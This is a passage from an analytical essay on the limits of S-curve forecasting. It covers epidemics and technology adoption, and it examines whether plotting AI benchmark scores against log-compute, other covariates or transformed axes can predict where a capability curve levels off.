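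Sandberg and colleagues point out that an epidemic forecast can be wrong but useful if it frightens a government into acting and cases then stay low. Such responses make forecasts too high, so they can't explain why the COVID-19 forecasts were too low. Later waves of infection and failures of government explain part of the gap. A single logistic curve has no second wave, so no amount of first-wave data would have let it predict one.

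Policy can also make a curve look finished when it isn't. Yearly solar installations in Italy and Spain dropped sharply after the last boost to the market disappeared, according to *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about*. The fitted market potential was then close to the number already installed. When the researchers instead fixed the potential slightly above the minimum target, the drop looked like a temporary shock that the market had yet to absorb. The data alone were not enough to tell which interpretation was right.

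Debecker and Modis's 2020 paper shows how easily the two kinds of error mix. For each of 25 countries whose first wave of COVID-19 was at least 95% complete, they fitted one logistic curve to data up to the peak in daily cases and another to the whole wave. The whole-wave curves were less steep, with later midpoints and higher ceilings. They attribute the difference to government measures and conclude that slowing the spread probably increased the total number of infections.

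Debecker and Modis's earlier findings suggest another explanation. If early fits tend to put the ceiling too low, and low ceilings go with steep curves, adding the rest of the data will raise the ceiling and reduce the steepness even where policy had no effect. They treat the early fits as accurate enough for the comparison, with typical errors of 20% for the ceiling, 5% for the steepness and one day for the midpoint. But those are margins of random error, and averaging across the 25 countries would not remove a bias they all shared. Daud (2021), in *Comment on "Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19"*, notes that studies contradict one another on whether flattening the curve changes the total.

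### Modis's defence of S-curves

Modis knows about these failures and still thinks S-curves can be used to forecast. He considers logistic growth a natural law and thinks a forecast usually fails because someone applied the law where it did not hold. He requires a well-defined "species" that can multiply, and competition over a limited resource, which he calls a niche. The species can be non-biological, such as a model of computer spreading through its market. A good fit to a large section of an S-curve can also justify using one, but only late in the process.

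He also limits his forecasts to "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that occurred during the period the data covers. When marketers objected that a rival might launch a powerful new product, he asked how often that had happened before. If rivals had launched many such products, their effect was already in the curve. An event of a kind not seen in that period, such as a nuclear war, would be a valid reason to doubt the forecast.

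Modis's best example, in *Prediction* (1992), is an S-curve that passed close to all 28 quarterly sales figures for the VAX 11/750, a minicomputer. In 1985 he concluded that the product was nearing the end of its life. The marketers disagreed and planned new promotions, but sales over the next three years followed his curve. Sales were already slowing in 1985, however, so he made this forecast after the inflection point.

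Another of Modis's forecasts, for the number of American Nobel laureates, was 18% too low after ten years. He attributes this to bad luck, since his tables allow an error of about 20%. One miss can't rule that out, but an error in this direction is what we would expect from the bias towards low ceilings, even though he had tried to correct for it.

His conditions leave a lot to judgement. In 2007 Modis fitted S-curves to Microsoft's inflation-adjusted quarterly revenue and to its cumulative revenue, and got very different forecasts. He preferred the cumulative version and thought that Microsoft's niche could be half full, which would put quarterly revenue at its peak. Annual revenue has since grown from $51 billion in the 2007 financial year to $282 billion in 2025, well ahead of inflation. Modis had allowed that Microsoft might change so much that it became a different species, and arguably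 cloud computing did this. But if such a change can be recognised only afterwards, people relying on the forecast can't use the condition to tell in advance whether it will hold.

AI benchmarks meet these conditions only in part. They have a finite number of questions, just as a niche has a finite size, but correct answers do not multiply or compete for a limited resource. The idea of natural circumstances applies better. If new training methods appeared regularly while the data accumulated, another new method is no reason to expect the trend to break.

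### Knowing the ceiling

Outside knowledge of the ceiling should help most. Baek and colleagues find that the rates of imitation and infection are easy to learn from a few observations, and that nearly all the difficulty comes from estimating the size of the population, which limits how high the curve can rise. They used outside information about population size to build one of the first county-level forecasts of COVID-19 in the United States.

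The ceiling has to be in the same units as the data. A county's population is public, but if tests detect an unknown share of infections, the ceiling on recorded cases remains unknown. Baek and colleagues prove that observing a fixed share of an SIR epidemic gives the same curve as observing all of a smaller epidemic with the same rates, so forecasters can't distinguish the two from case records alone.

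Estimating the ceiling from the same early data can't replace independent evidence of it. Tátrai and Várallyay suggested in 2020 that logistic forecasts become reliable once cases pass a third of the ceiling, but their estimates of the ceiling were far too low. Sandberg and colleagues observe that a forecast could therefore meet this threshold long before a third of the cases had occurred, and they would trust the rule only where independent evidence supports the ceiling.

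For a disease, theory offers some knowledge that can help a forecast. If each infected person would infect R0 others in a population without immunity, the ideal herd-immunity level is 1 - 1/R0 of the population, which is half if R0 is 2 and two-thirds if it is 3. The formula assumes that everyone mixes at random, and R0 is itself very uncertain early in an outbreak of a new disease.

### Knowing how the growth works

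Sandberg and colleagues tested how much knowing a logistic curve's growth rate improves estimates of its ceiling. They took five points from a curve with ceiling 1, growth rate 1 and midpoint 0, at each whole unit from -5 to -1, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then estimated the ceiling by Bayesian updating, treating all values from 0 to 2 as equally likely before seeing the data. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, and they concluded that knowing the growth rate improves the estimate.

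The choice of prior undermines this conclusion. A uniform prior from 0 to 2 has a mean of 1, which is the true ceiling, so a forecaster who ignored the data would have been right every time. An average close to 1 may therefore mean only that the data barely moved the estimate. Where the steepness was unknown, the data moved the estimate away from the true ceiling.

Individual runs also varied around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.14 when the steepness was unknown and 0.19 when it was known. Combining this scatter with the error in the average gives a root-mean-square error of 0.18 with the steepness unknown and 0.19 with it known. On this measure, knowing the steepness did not improve a typical single forecast. A fairer test would draw the true ceiling at random from the prior in each run.

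There is a stronger case that knowing the growth rate helps. In the earlier example of four models tested before the midpoint, knowing it lowers the smallest possible standard error of the ceiling from 4.9 to 1.5 times the ceiling's value, so the error is still larger than the ceiling.

A forecaster who understands why something grows may be able to do without a fitted S-curve. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* compared its Bass model with four models of how individual households behave:

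| Model | Average error on later quarters |
|---|---|
| Households weigh installing now against waiting | 15.6% |
| Statistical model of when each household installs | 21.8% |
| Households look ahead only in part | 26.4% |
| Households consider only whether installing pays today | 43.4% |
| Bass model fitted to total installations | 47.2% |

The best model cut the error by two-thirds. But the model in which households ignore the future did little better than the Bass curve, and a purely statistical model of individual households beat both. Detailed data therefore probably account for some of the improvement, and modeling a mechanism helps much less when an important part of it is wrong.

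Even forecasters who know the right mechanism can be unable to predict the rest of a curve if the early data come from an unusual group. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two outbreaks, each in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. Immunity and incubation periods differed between the outbreaks, yet the case counts matched for 18 days before diverging sharply. The same may happen with new products, because the enthusiasts who buy first can differ from everyone else.

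Knowledge of a mechanism may also apply to only one stage of progress. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the airspeed record as a succession of three or four technologies, each of which improved until it reached its limits. An engineer could have calculated that ramjets would top out at about 3,500 km/h, but predicting whether anyone would pay to develop a successor required knowledge of economics.

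### Borrowing from completed curves

Forecasters can use a completed S-curve from a similar case to estimate the rest of an unfinished one. Modis cites the decline of steam locomotives, which followed parallel S-curves in the United States and the Soviet Union, ten years apart. An analyst with the American figures could have forecast the Soviet ones. But Modis calls the similarity deceptive, because American transport was by then moving from rail to road and the Soviet Union depended on its railways in a different way. The parallel curves measured only the share of locomotives running on steam, not the importance of railways in each country.

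Such comparisons are most useful for predicting shares, because countries and markets differ in size. They are less useful for the growth rate, which a forecaster can usually estimate from early data. The forecaster also has to pick the comparison before knowing how the new curve ends. In early 2020, the completed Chinese outbreaks were an obvious model for other countries, but they did not help predict the waves that followed elsewhere.

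### Treating the fitted ceiling as a lower bound

A forecaster with no outside knowledge can at least allow for the fact that early fits usually put the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound on the true one. Modis makes several fits that weight the data points differently and keeps the highest ceiling that seems reasonable, which usually comes from the fit that gives the most weight to recent points. His Nobel forecast used this correction and was still too low.

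The advice is less helpful for predicting dates. If the fitted inflection point is close to the present and the true one is probably later, the forecaster learns only that the curve may not have reached its inflection point yet.

The error is not always in the same direction. Sandberg and colleagues would treat the fitted ceiling as an upper bound if growth meets strong resistance almost from the start. *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates* examined simulated data and 12 real records of product adoption. When sales had a longer late tail than the Bass model allows, the fitted ceiling fell as more data arrived, so the early estimates had been too high. A forecaster therefore needs some idea of the shape of the later curve before treating a fitted ceiling as a lower bound.

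## Why is compute put on a logarithmic scale, and what are the alternatives?

Most of the forecasts in the previous section plotted growth against time. AI researchers more often fit S-curves against log-compute, for four reasons. Only one of these, the way loss falls with compute, is relevant to the curve's shape.

### Four reasons for log-compute

A language model's loss (its prediction error on text) falls roughly as a power of its training compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* uses the formula

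loss = 1.7 + 1070 C^(-0.155)

where C is the number of operations. No amount of training removes the 1.7, and the rest is reducible loss. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies reducible loss by 10^(-0.155), or 0.70, whether the increase is from 10^20 to 10^21 or from 10^25 to 10^26. Equal steps in log-compute therefore bring equal proportional cuts in reducible loss, which isn't true of compute itself or of its square root.

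This regularity concerns loss, but forecasters usually want to predict benchmark scores. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected benchmark results for 77 models from 21 families, each a set of models built to one recipe at different sizes. They condensed the results into a few measures, the most important of which is roughly a weighted average of all the scores. Within the families whose compute they could work out, this measure rose along a straight line in log-compute, and the line accounted for more than 90% of the variation. This is limited evidence that the relationship is straight, because developers usually train a family at only three to five sizes. If three models evenly spaced in log-compute showed a second gain twice as large as the first, a straight line would still account for 96% of the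 variation.

Another reason is that training compute varies too widely to show clearly on an ordinary axis. OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took about 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. On an ordinary axis one metre long, with zero at the left end and Grok 4 at the right, GPT-4 would be 4 centimetres from the left end, GPT-3 0.6 millimetres and GPT-2 less than a hundredth of a millimetre.

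That is a good reason to draw the graph on a log axis, but the fit depends on whether x in the logistic formula stands for log-compute or compute itself, not on how the graph is drawn. If x is raw compute and an untrained model scores no more than 1% of the ceiling, the curve must rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling within a 2.8-fold increase in compute. The invented curve in the first section needs a 160-fold increase for the same rise. A logistic in raw compute can't fit any benchmark on which scores rise that gradually.

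A logarithmic scale also suits the way compute budgets grow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Developers think of the next model as a multiple of the last one, so a scale on which every tenfold increase covers the same distance is convenient. This reason for using a logarithmic scale depends only on how developers spend, so it would hold however scores depended on compute.

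The last reason is that errors in compute estimates are proportional. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so researchers estimate it from the chips and training time or from the size of the model and its data. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sorts its figures into three grades, with 90% confidence that the true value is within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate. GPT-4's estimate is in the least certain grade. On a log axis, an error of a given factor has the same width for a small model as for a large one.

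Errors in the compute estimates still matter on a log axis, because they scatter the points sideways and flatten the fitted curve. Suppose the models are spread evenly along the log axis over four orders of magnitude of compute, and the error in each estimate is independent of the true value. A straight line fitted to the points will on average be 22% less steep than it should be if the estimates are good to within a factor of 10, and 38% less steep if they are good only to within a factor of 31.

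For some models with little public information, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. It fits S-curves to better-documented models, then uses those curves to estimate how much compute would produce the scores. It advises leaving these models out of any study of how scores depend on compute. Including them would make the study circular, biasing it toward S-curves, because their compute estimates already assume that shape.

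### The inflection point depends on the axis

Take a logistic curve in log-compute with a chance floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. Written in terms of raw compute C, it is

p = C^b / (C^b + M^b)

Here M is the compute at the midpoint, and b is the steepness per tenfold increase in compute, divided by 2.303 (the natural logarithm of 10). The odds of success, p/(1 - p), equal (C/M)^b, so they grow in proportion to compute raised to the power b.

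On a log axis the slope is proportional to p(1 - p), which is greatest at p = 0.5. On an ordinary axis the slope is

dp/dC = b p(1 - p) / C

The division by C moves the steepest point to the left. Setting the derivative of this slope to zero gives b(1 - 2p) = 1, so the inflection point lies at

p = (b - 1) / (2b)

C = M ((b - 1) / (b + 1))^(1/b)

If b is 2, the inflection point on an ordinary axis is at a score of 25%, which the model reaches at 0.58 times the midpoint compute. A model that scores 40% is then past the inflection point on an ordinary axis but before it on a log axis. If b is 1 or less, the curve on an ordinary axis has no inflection point at any positive score. With b = 0.5, for example, it is steepest at the start and flattens from there, so it is not S-shaped.

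| b | Steepness per tenfold increase | Score at inflection, ordinary axis | Compute at inflection | Increase in compute from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | none | none | 6,561-fold |
| 1 | 2.3 | none | none | 81-fold |
| 2 | 4.6 | 25% | 0.58 M | 9-fold |
| 4 | 9.2 | 37.5% | 0.88 M | 3-fold |

A logistic in log-compute is therefore S-shaped on an ordinary axis only if it climbs from 10% to 90% with less than an 81-fold increase in compute. The invented curve in the first section, with a steepness of 2 per tenfold increase, has a b of 0.87, so it is not S-shaped on an ordinary axis. It gains 27 points between 10^22 and 10^23 operations and another 27 between 10^23 and 10^24, but the second gain takes ten times as many additional operations.

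Any claim that a capability has or hasn't passed its inflection point should specify whether compute is on a logarithmic or linear axis, because the inflection point can differ between the two. The compute at which a score reaches its midpoint or 80% is the same on both. The early tail also looks different on the two axes. A score that grows exponentially in log-compute grows in proportion to C^b, where C is raw compute, so if b is below 1, each additional unit of compute adds less to the score from the beginning.

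*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* writes its S-curve directly in raw compute. The formula describes how a single run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) progresses from its starting score to its ceiling:

share of the gain achieved = 1 / (1 + (M/C)^b)

The fitted exponents for two versions of the training method were 2.01 and 1.77, which would put the inflection points at 25% and 22% of the gain on an ordinary compute axis. But there is little evidence for the lower bend of these curves, because the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), when the reward rose quickly and almost linearly.

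Far above the midpoint, this S-curve turns into a ceiling minus a power law:

score ≈ ceiling - D C^(-b)

where D is a constant. With an exponent of 2, the two formulas differ by only about 1% of the total gain at three times the midpoint compute, but they give very different ceilings when earlier data enter the fit. In one run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the score levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours put the ceiling at 100%, and starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours brought it down to 74%. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times. A power law can't follow the curve near its midpoint, so data from there distort the estimate of the ceiling.

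### Two routes from loss to score

The power law for loss leads to a logistic curve in log-compute only with a further assumption about how scores depend on loss. Two assumptions that look much alike have very different consequences. For both, write the loss as

loss = E + A C^(-a)

where E is the part that no training can remove and A C^(-a) is the reducible loss.

Suppose that the logit of the score is linear in the logarithm of reducible loss, with constants u and v:

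logit(p) = u - v log(A C^(-a)) = (u - v log A) + va log C

The logit is then linear in log-compute, so the score follows a logistic curve with b = va and a ceiling of 100%. If a is 0.155, the exponent from *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a b of 1 requires a v of about 6.5, so halving the reducible loss multiplies the odds of success by nearly 90.

Now suppose instead that the logit is linear in the loss itself:

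logit(p) = u - w(E + A C^(-a))

As compute grows, the last term approaches zero and the logit approaches u - wE. The score therefore levels off at 1/(1 + exp(wE - u)), always below 100%, even though the formula has no separate ceiling. With an exponent of 0.155, each tenfold increase in compute adds 30% less to the logit than the one before.

The table applies both assumptions to an invented test of open-ended questions, using the loss formula from *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. The constants make both curves pass through 2% at 10^21 operations and 10% at 10^22.

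| Training compute | Reducible loss | Score if logit is linear in log reducible loss | Score if logit is linear in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.85 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 10^21 | 0.59 | 2% | 2% |
| 10^22 | 0.42 | 10% | 10% |
| 10^23 | 0.29 | 38% | 27% |
| 10^24 | 0.20 | 77% | 45% |
| 10^25 | 0.14 | 95% | 60% |
| 10^26 | 0.10 | 99% | 69% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100% | 85% |

A forecaster whose best model scores 10% would need to know which column applies, but early data help little. If the forecaster tested a third model at 10^20 operations, they would have to distinguish a score of 0.37% from one of 0.18%, which takes about 4,000 questions even if the other two scores are exact.

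Researchers have used both forms. Ruan and colleagues model the logit of the score as linear in log-compute within each model family, following earlier studies of benchmark scores. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* fits MMLU scores with a logistic curve in loss. It sets the curve's maximum at 80%, but the loss can't fall below 1.7, so the fitted scores must level off somewhat below that maximum. The paper calculates the losses from each model's size and training data with a scaling law rather than measuring them, so the fit can't show that loss predicts scores better than compute does.

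The power law doesn't favour either assumption. One argument for a ceiling below 100% is that human text contains mistakes, and a perfect predictor of human text would reproduce them, but later training to give correct answers could remove that limit. The Gompertz curve from the first section is a third possibility. It makes the logarithm of the score linear in reducible loss, so it behaves like the right-hand column while scores are low, but it rises to 100%.

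### Parameter count, effective compute, loss and release date

Parameter count is a simple substitute for compute. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens, so if developers increase tokens in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of the parameter count. Base-10 log-compute then rises by two units for every tenfold increase in parameters, so a curve that is logistic in log-compute is also logistic in log-parameters.

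Without such a rule, parameter count can be badly misleading. Training a model on ten trillion tokens takes ten times as much compute as training one of the same size on one trillion, but both are at the same point on a parameter-count axis. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* warns that developers may now train small models on far more data than the usual ratio, or teach them with the outputs of larger models, to make them cheaper to run. Some models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so they have two parameter counts, total and active. Epoch AI uses the active count when it estimates compute.

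Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by an efficiency factor that accounts for better algorithms. That factor is very uncertain. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and others that algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, whereas *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in 2025, puts the yearly gain at about sixfold. Over three years these rates compound to 22-fold and 216-fold, which differ by a factor of about ten, or one unit of log-compute. Researchers also infer the efficiency factor largely from performance, by estimating how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one, so performance affects both axes of a graph of scores against effective compute.

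Using a single efficiency factor also assumes that better methods only shift the curve to the left. Ord thinks algorithmic progress has done this so far, cutting the compute needed for a given quality to about a third each year without changing how fast that compute rises with quality. Ruan and colleagues let each model family have its own slope as well as its own starting point. In reinforcement learning, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports changes that a shift can't describe. Letting a model write answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling, so the two curves crossed. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

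Loss would be an attractive covariate if scores depended on nothing else, because it reflects more efficient training methods without a correction factor. However, losses are comparable only between models tested on the same text, and a future model's loss must first be predicted from compute. Using the logarithm of reducible loss also requires an accurate value of E. Suppose a model has a measured loss of 1.843. If E is 1.70, its reducible loss is 0.143, which corresponds to 10^25 operations under the formula above. If E is 1.75 and the other constants stay the same, its reducible loss is 0.093, which corresponds to 1.6 × 10^26 operations. A 3% error in E thus moves the model by 1.2 units of log-compute.

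Release dates are public, which makes them the most convenient covariate. If training compute grows by the same factor every year, log-compute rises linearly with time, so a logistic curve in log-compute is also a logistic curve in time. At Epoch AI's current estimate of fivefold growth a year, log-compute rises by 0.7 a year, slightly slower than in Kearns's plot, which starts in 2017. A curve with a steepness of 2 per tenfold increase in compute would then have a steepness of 1.4 per year. If methods stayed the same, the best score would climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling in 3.1 years.

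Several trends could slow that growth. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their computing faster than the world as a whole, but Epoch AI notes that once the top developers use a much larger share of the world's chips, their growth will depend more directly on chip production. Training runs have also grown 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth would fall to 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

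If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year when the best model was at the midpoint, the climb from there to 90% would take 2.8 years instead of 1.6. A forecast based on dates would be more than a year too early, while one based on compute would still be correct. If the slowdown came when the best score was 10%, the yearly rate of improvement would drop by 43%, and a forecaster fitting an S-curve to dates could mistake the drop for the approach of a ceiling.

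Dates can also mislead when compute grows steadily. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. At roughly that time, developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI describes the growth of training compute since 2020 with a single rate, so something other than the amount of training compute probably caused the faster rise.

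### Ord's objection to log-compute charts

When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published two charts in which accuracy on competition mathematics rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute. Ord argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that many people misread such charts. On the more familiar chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, a straight line means exponential growth. With a logarithmic horizontal axis, it means that each additional point of accuracy multiplies the compute required by the same factor, so the compute required grows exponentially with accuracy.

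Brute force typically requires exponentially rising amounts of compute. Ord compares o1's charts with an experiment that used only brute force, in which researchers ran language models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best solution. The results also looked like a straight line on a log axis between about 20% and 80%, and like an S-curve over a wider range.

The mathematics for a single question shows why. If each attempt succeeds with a small probability q, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

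1 - (1 - q)^n ≈ 1 - exp(-qn)

The chance of solving a problem at least once in n independent attempts follows an S-curve when plotted against log n, but flattens from the first attempt onwards when plotted against n. The S-curve has its inflection point at 63% and climbs from 10% to 90% with a 22-fold increase in attempts. An S-curve in log-compute can therefore appear even when the model isn't improving, so we can infer little from it about whether a method is good.

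Ord's point about cost doesn't make log-compute any worse for forecasting. In *The Scaling Paradox*, he calls the scaling of language models "poor but predictable". If a score has risen 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute, the forecast for the next tenfold increase is another 15 points, however much it costs.

How bad the scaling looks also depends on what one measures. Ord calculates from OpenAI's 2020 scaling study that halving the total loss took a millionfold increase in compute. With the formula in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, halving the reducible loss takes a little under 90 times the compute. On a logistic curve, the compute needed rises exponentially with the score only in the middle stretch. If b is 2, each extra operation adds more to the score than the last one until the score reaches 25%, so up to there each further point takes less additional compute. Near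 the ceiling, the compute needed for another point rises faster than exponentially.

His argument matters more for forecasts of dates, because someone has to pay for each increase in compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a 2026 online discussion of his essays, Ord writes that gains from exponentially growing inputs can't continue forever. A commenter there asks about OpenAI's counterargument that the value of better models may also be growing exponentially, in which case revenue could pay for the compute. Ord had already allowed for this possibility in *The Scaling Paradox*.

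Funding for compute has continued so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate about 90 times its spending in 2023. If funding ran out, developers would stop moving along the compute axis, but the curve would not change.

### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

All of this assumes that each model has one compute figure. That was nearly true for early language models, because almost all their compute went into pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Recent models also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and for inference, which means running the finished model.

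DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, which *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* puts at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Adding that to the total moves the model only 0.02 units to the right on a log-compute axis. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would move it a further 0.12 units, and another tenfold increase would move it 0.54 units more. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3.

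Plotting scores against total training compute can create an S-shape where none exists. Suppose a score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, while pretraining compute stays fixed. At first the score rises almost vertically, because the extra training hardly changes the total. Once reinforcement learning makes up most of the total, each gain covers a much longer horizontal distance and the curve bends. A forecaster could easily mistake that bend for an inflection point. Plotting against pretraining compute alone is no better, because all of these models would have the same horizontal position but different scores. Epoch AI's database records compute for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) in a separate column, so researchers who use it have to decide which figure to use.

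Inference compute causes a different difficulty because one trained model can have many scores, depending on how long it works on each question. OpenAI's first o3 results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, came from two settings. One used more than ten times as much inference compute as the low-compute version of o1, and the other used more than a thousand times as much. No o1 result used the same amount of compute as an o3 result, so Ord considered the chart comparing them only weak evidence of how much better o3 was.

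One way to return to a single axis is to find the rate at which one kind of compute substitutes for another. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* assumes that doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. If so, the logarithm of their product could replace log-compute, but the assumption may not hold for every task or over a wide range. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* avoids the question by fixing the model and its data and varying only the reinforcement learning. It leaves a formula combining reinforcement learning with pretraining compute and model size to future work.

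Total training compute would be a good covariate again if developers kept pretraining and reinforcement learning in a fixed ratio and tested every model with the same inference budget. Ord predicts in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that developers will return to scaling pretraining alongside reinforcement learning and inference once they have found the best mix. Until they do, a fit that includes both older models and reasoning models will combine points from several curves.

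## Can redrawing the axes make an S-curve predictable?

Replacing compute with log-compute can move an inflection point or remove it. Every rising curve also has an axis on which the whole curve is a straight line, which would be easy to extend, but constructing that axis requires the scores that the forecaster wants to predict.

### Every rising curve is straight on some axis

Suppose that scores follow y = f(x), where x is log-compute and f is strictly increasing, so that more compute always means a higher score. Give each model a new horizontal position:

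u = f(x)

Since y and u both equal f(x), every model has y = u, and a graph of y against u is a straight line with a slope of 1. The new axis also keeps the models in their old order, because f is strictly increasing. The proof uses no other property of f, so it works for a logistic curve, an exponential or a curve with a sudden jump.

The table applies this to six invented scores.

| Log-compute | Score | Position on the new axis |
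|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 2 |
| 21 | 4% | 4 |
| 22 | 9% | 9 |
| 23 | 19% | 19 |
| 24 | 34% | 34 |
| 25 | 50% | 50 |
| 26 | unknown | unknown |

The six points lie on the line, so R-squared, the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for, is 100%. To predict the score of a seventh model, trained with 10^26 operations, the forecaster has to read the height of the line at the model's position on the new axis. But that position is f(26), the unknown score itself. One forecaster might guess that the next tenfold increase will add 16 points, like the last one, and place the model at 66, while another might guess half as many and place it at 58. Both fit the first six scores perfectly, and in each case the score predicted by the line is the one the forecaster guessed.

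Redrawing the vertical axis doesn't help either. The forecaster can make the graph straight by choosing a transformation that turns the six scores into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The seventh model should then be at 7, but the six scores define the transformation only for scores up to 50%, so nobody knows which score corresponds to 7.

### What relabelling leaves unchanged

The likelihood shows why no new axis can add information. If a model answers r of n questions correctly and a curve predicts a share p, the likelihood of that curve is, apart from a constant,

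product over models of p^r (1 - p)^(n - r)

Compute enters this formula only through the predicted shares. Relabelling the horizontal axis and rewriting the curve to match doesn't change any model's predicted share, so the likelihood stays the same. If two curves with ceilings of 60% and 90% fitted equally well before the relabelling, they still will afterwards. Relabelling therefore can't put an upper limit on the ceiling if the early data didn't already provide one.

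The ranking of the models also stays the same. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* makes the general point that ordinal scales record only order, so any transformation that preserves the order keeps the same information.

Transforming the scores can change a fitted line, because a least-squares fit to logits gives more weight to differences near the floor than a fit to raw scores does. The two fits use the same evidence but make different assumptions about noise. If the forecaster correctly transforms the noise model along with the scores, the likelihood of every curve changes by the same factor, so comparisons between curves stay the same.

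A better forecast from a new axis must therefore come from an assumption about how the transformation continues beyond the data.

### Different links through the same two scores

A forecaster who picks a standard link function does get a prediction, because its formula covers scores that no model has reached. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) gives two common alternatives to the logit:

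probit: Φ^(-1)(p)

complementary log-log: log(-log(1 - p))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the area under a bell curve to the left of a given value. Swapping success and failure in the complementary log-log gives a fourth link, the log-log, which corresponds to the Gompertz curve from the first section.

Suppose that one model scores 1% on an open-ended test and another, with ten times the compute, scores 10%. If a link g is linear in log-compute, the number of further tenfold steps needed to reach a score s is

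(g(s) - g(0.10)) / (g(0.10) - g(0.01))

For the logit and a score of 50%, this is (0 + 2.197) / (-2.197 + 4.595), or 0.92. The table lists the results for all four links, along with their equivalents in years, based on Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Link | Steps to 50% | Years to 50% | Steps to 90% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 0.80 | 1.1 | 1.31 | 1.9 |
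| Logit | 0.92 | 1.3 | 1.83 | 2.6 |
| Probit | 1.23 | 1.8 | 2.45 | 3.5 |
| Log-log (Gompertz) | 1.73 | 2.5 | 4.45 | 6.4 |

The dates predicted by the first three links span about seven months for a score of 50% and 20 months for a score of 90%. Reaching 90% would take 21, 68 or 284 times the compute the second model used, depending on the link. The Gompertz curve adds nearly three more years.

One more early score would hardly help distinguish between these curves. For a model halfway between the first two on the log scale, the logit predicts a score of 3.24% and the probit 3.56%. Even if the other two scores are exact, it would take about 12,000 questions to separate these predictions by two standard errors. The complementary log-log predicts 3.20%, and separating it from the logit would take about 800,000 questions.

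Statisticians often treat the choice of link as unimportant, and for many purposes it is. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, simulates data from a logistic model, fits them with a straight line and four links, and gets very similar predictions from all five. It also finds that logit coefficients are roughly 1.7 times probit coefficients. In *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* (2015), Gündüz and Fokoué prove that the logit and probit links always give the same yes-or-no predictions, meaning they agree on whether a probability is above or below one half. But their graphs show that the usual links coincide in the middle and separate in the tails.

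A forecaster with only early scores has to match the logit and probit curves in the tail, and they then diverge in the middle, the range being forecast. Matching them at 1% and 10% takes a ratio of 2.3 instead of 1.7.

Enough data from the tails can show which curve fits better. Gregory Lewis gives the example of chess in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress. Chess ratings were originally based on a normal distribution of performance, but later switched to a logistic curve because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve implied. If the two curves agree in the middle, an upset that has a 1 in 400 chance under the logistic curve has about a 1 in 4,800 chance under the normal curve, and a long record of games will reveal the difference. Lewis considers the tails of AI benchmarks too noisy for this.

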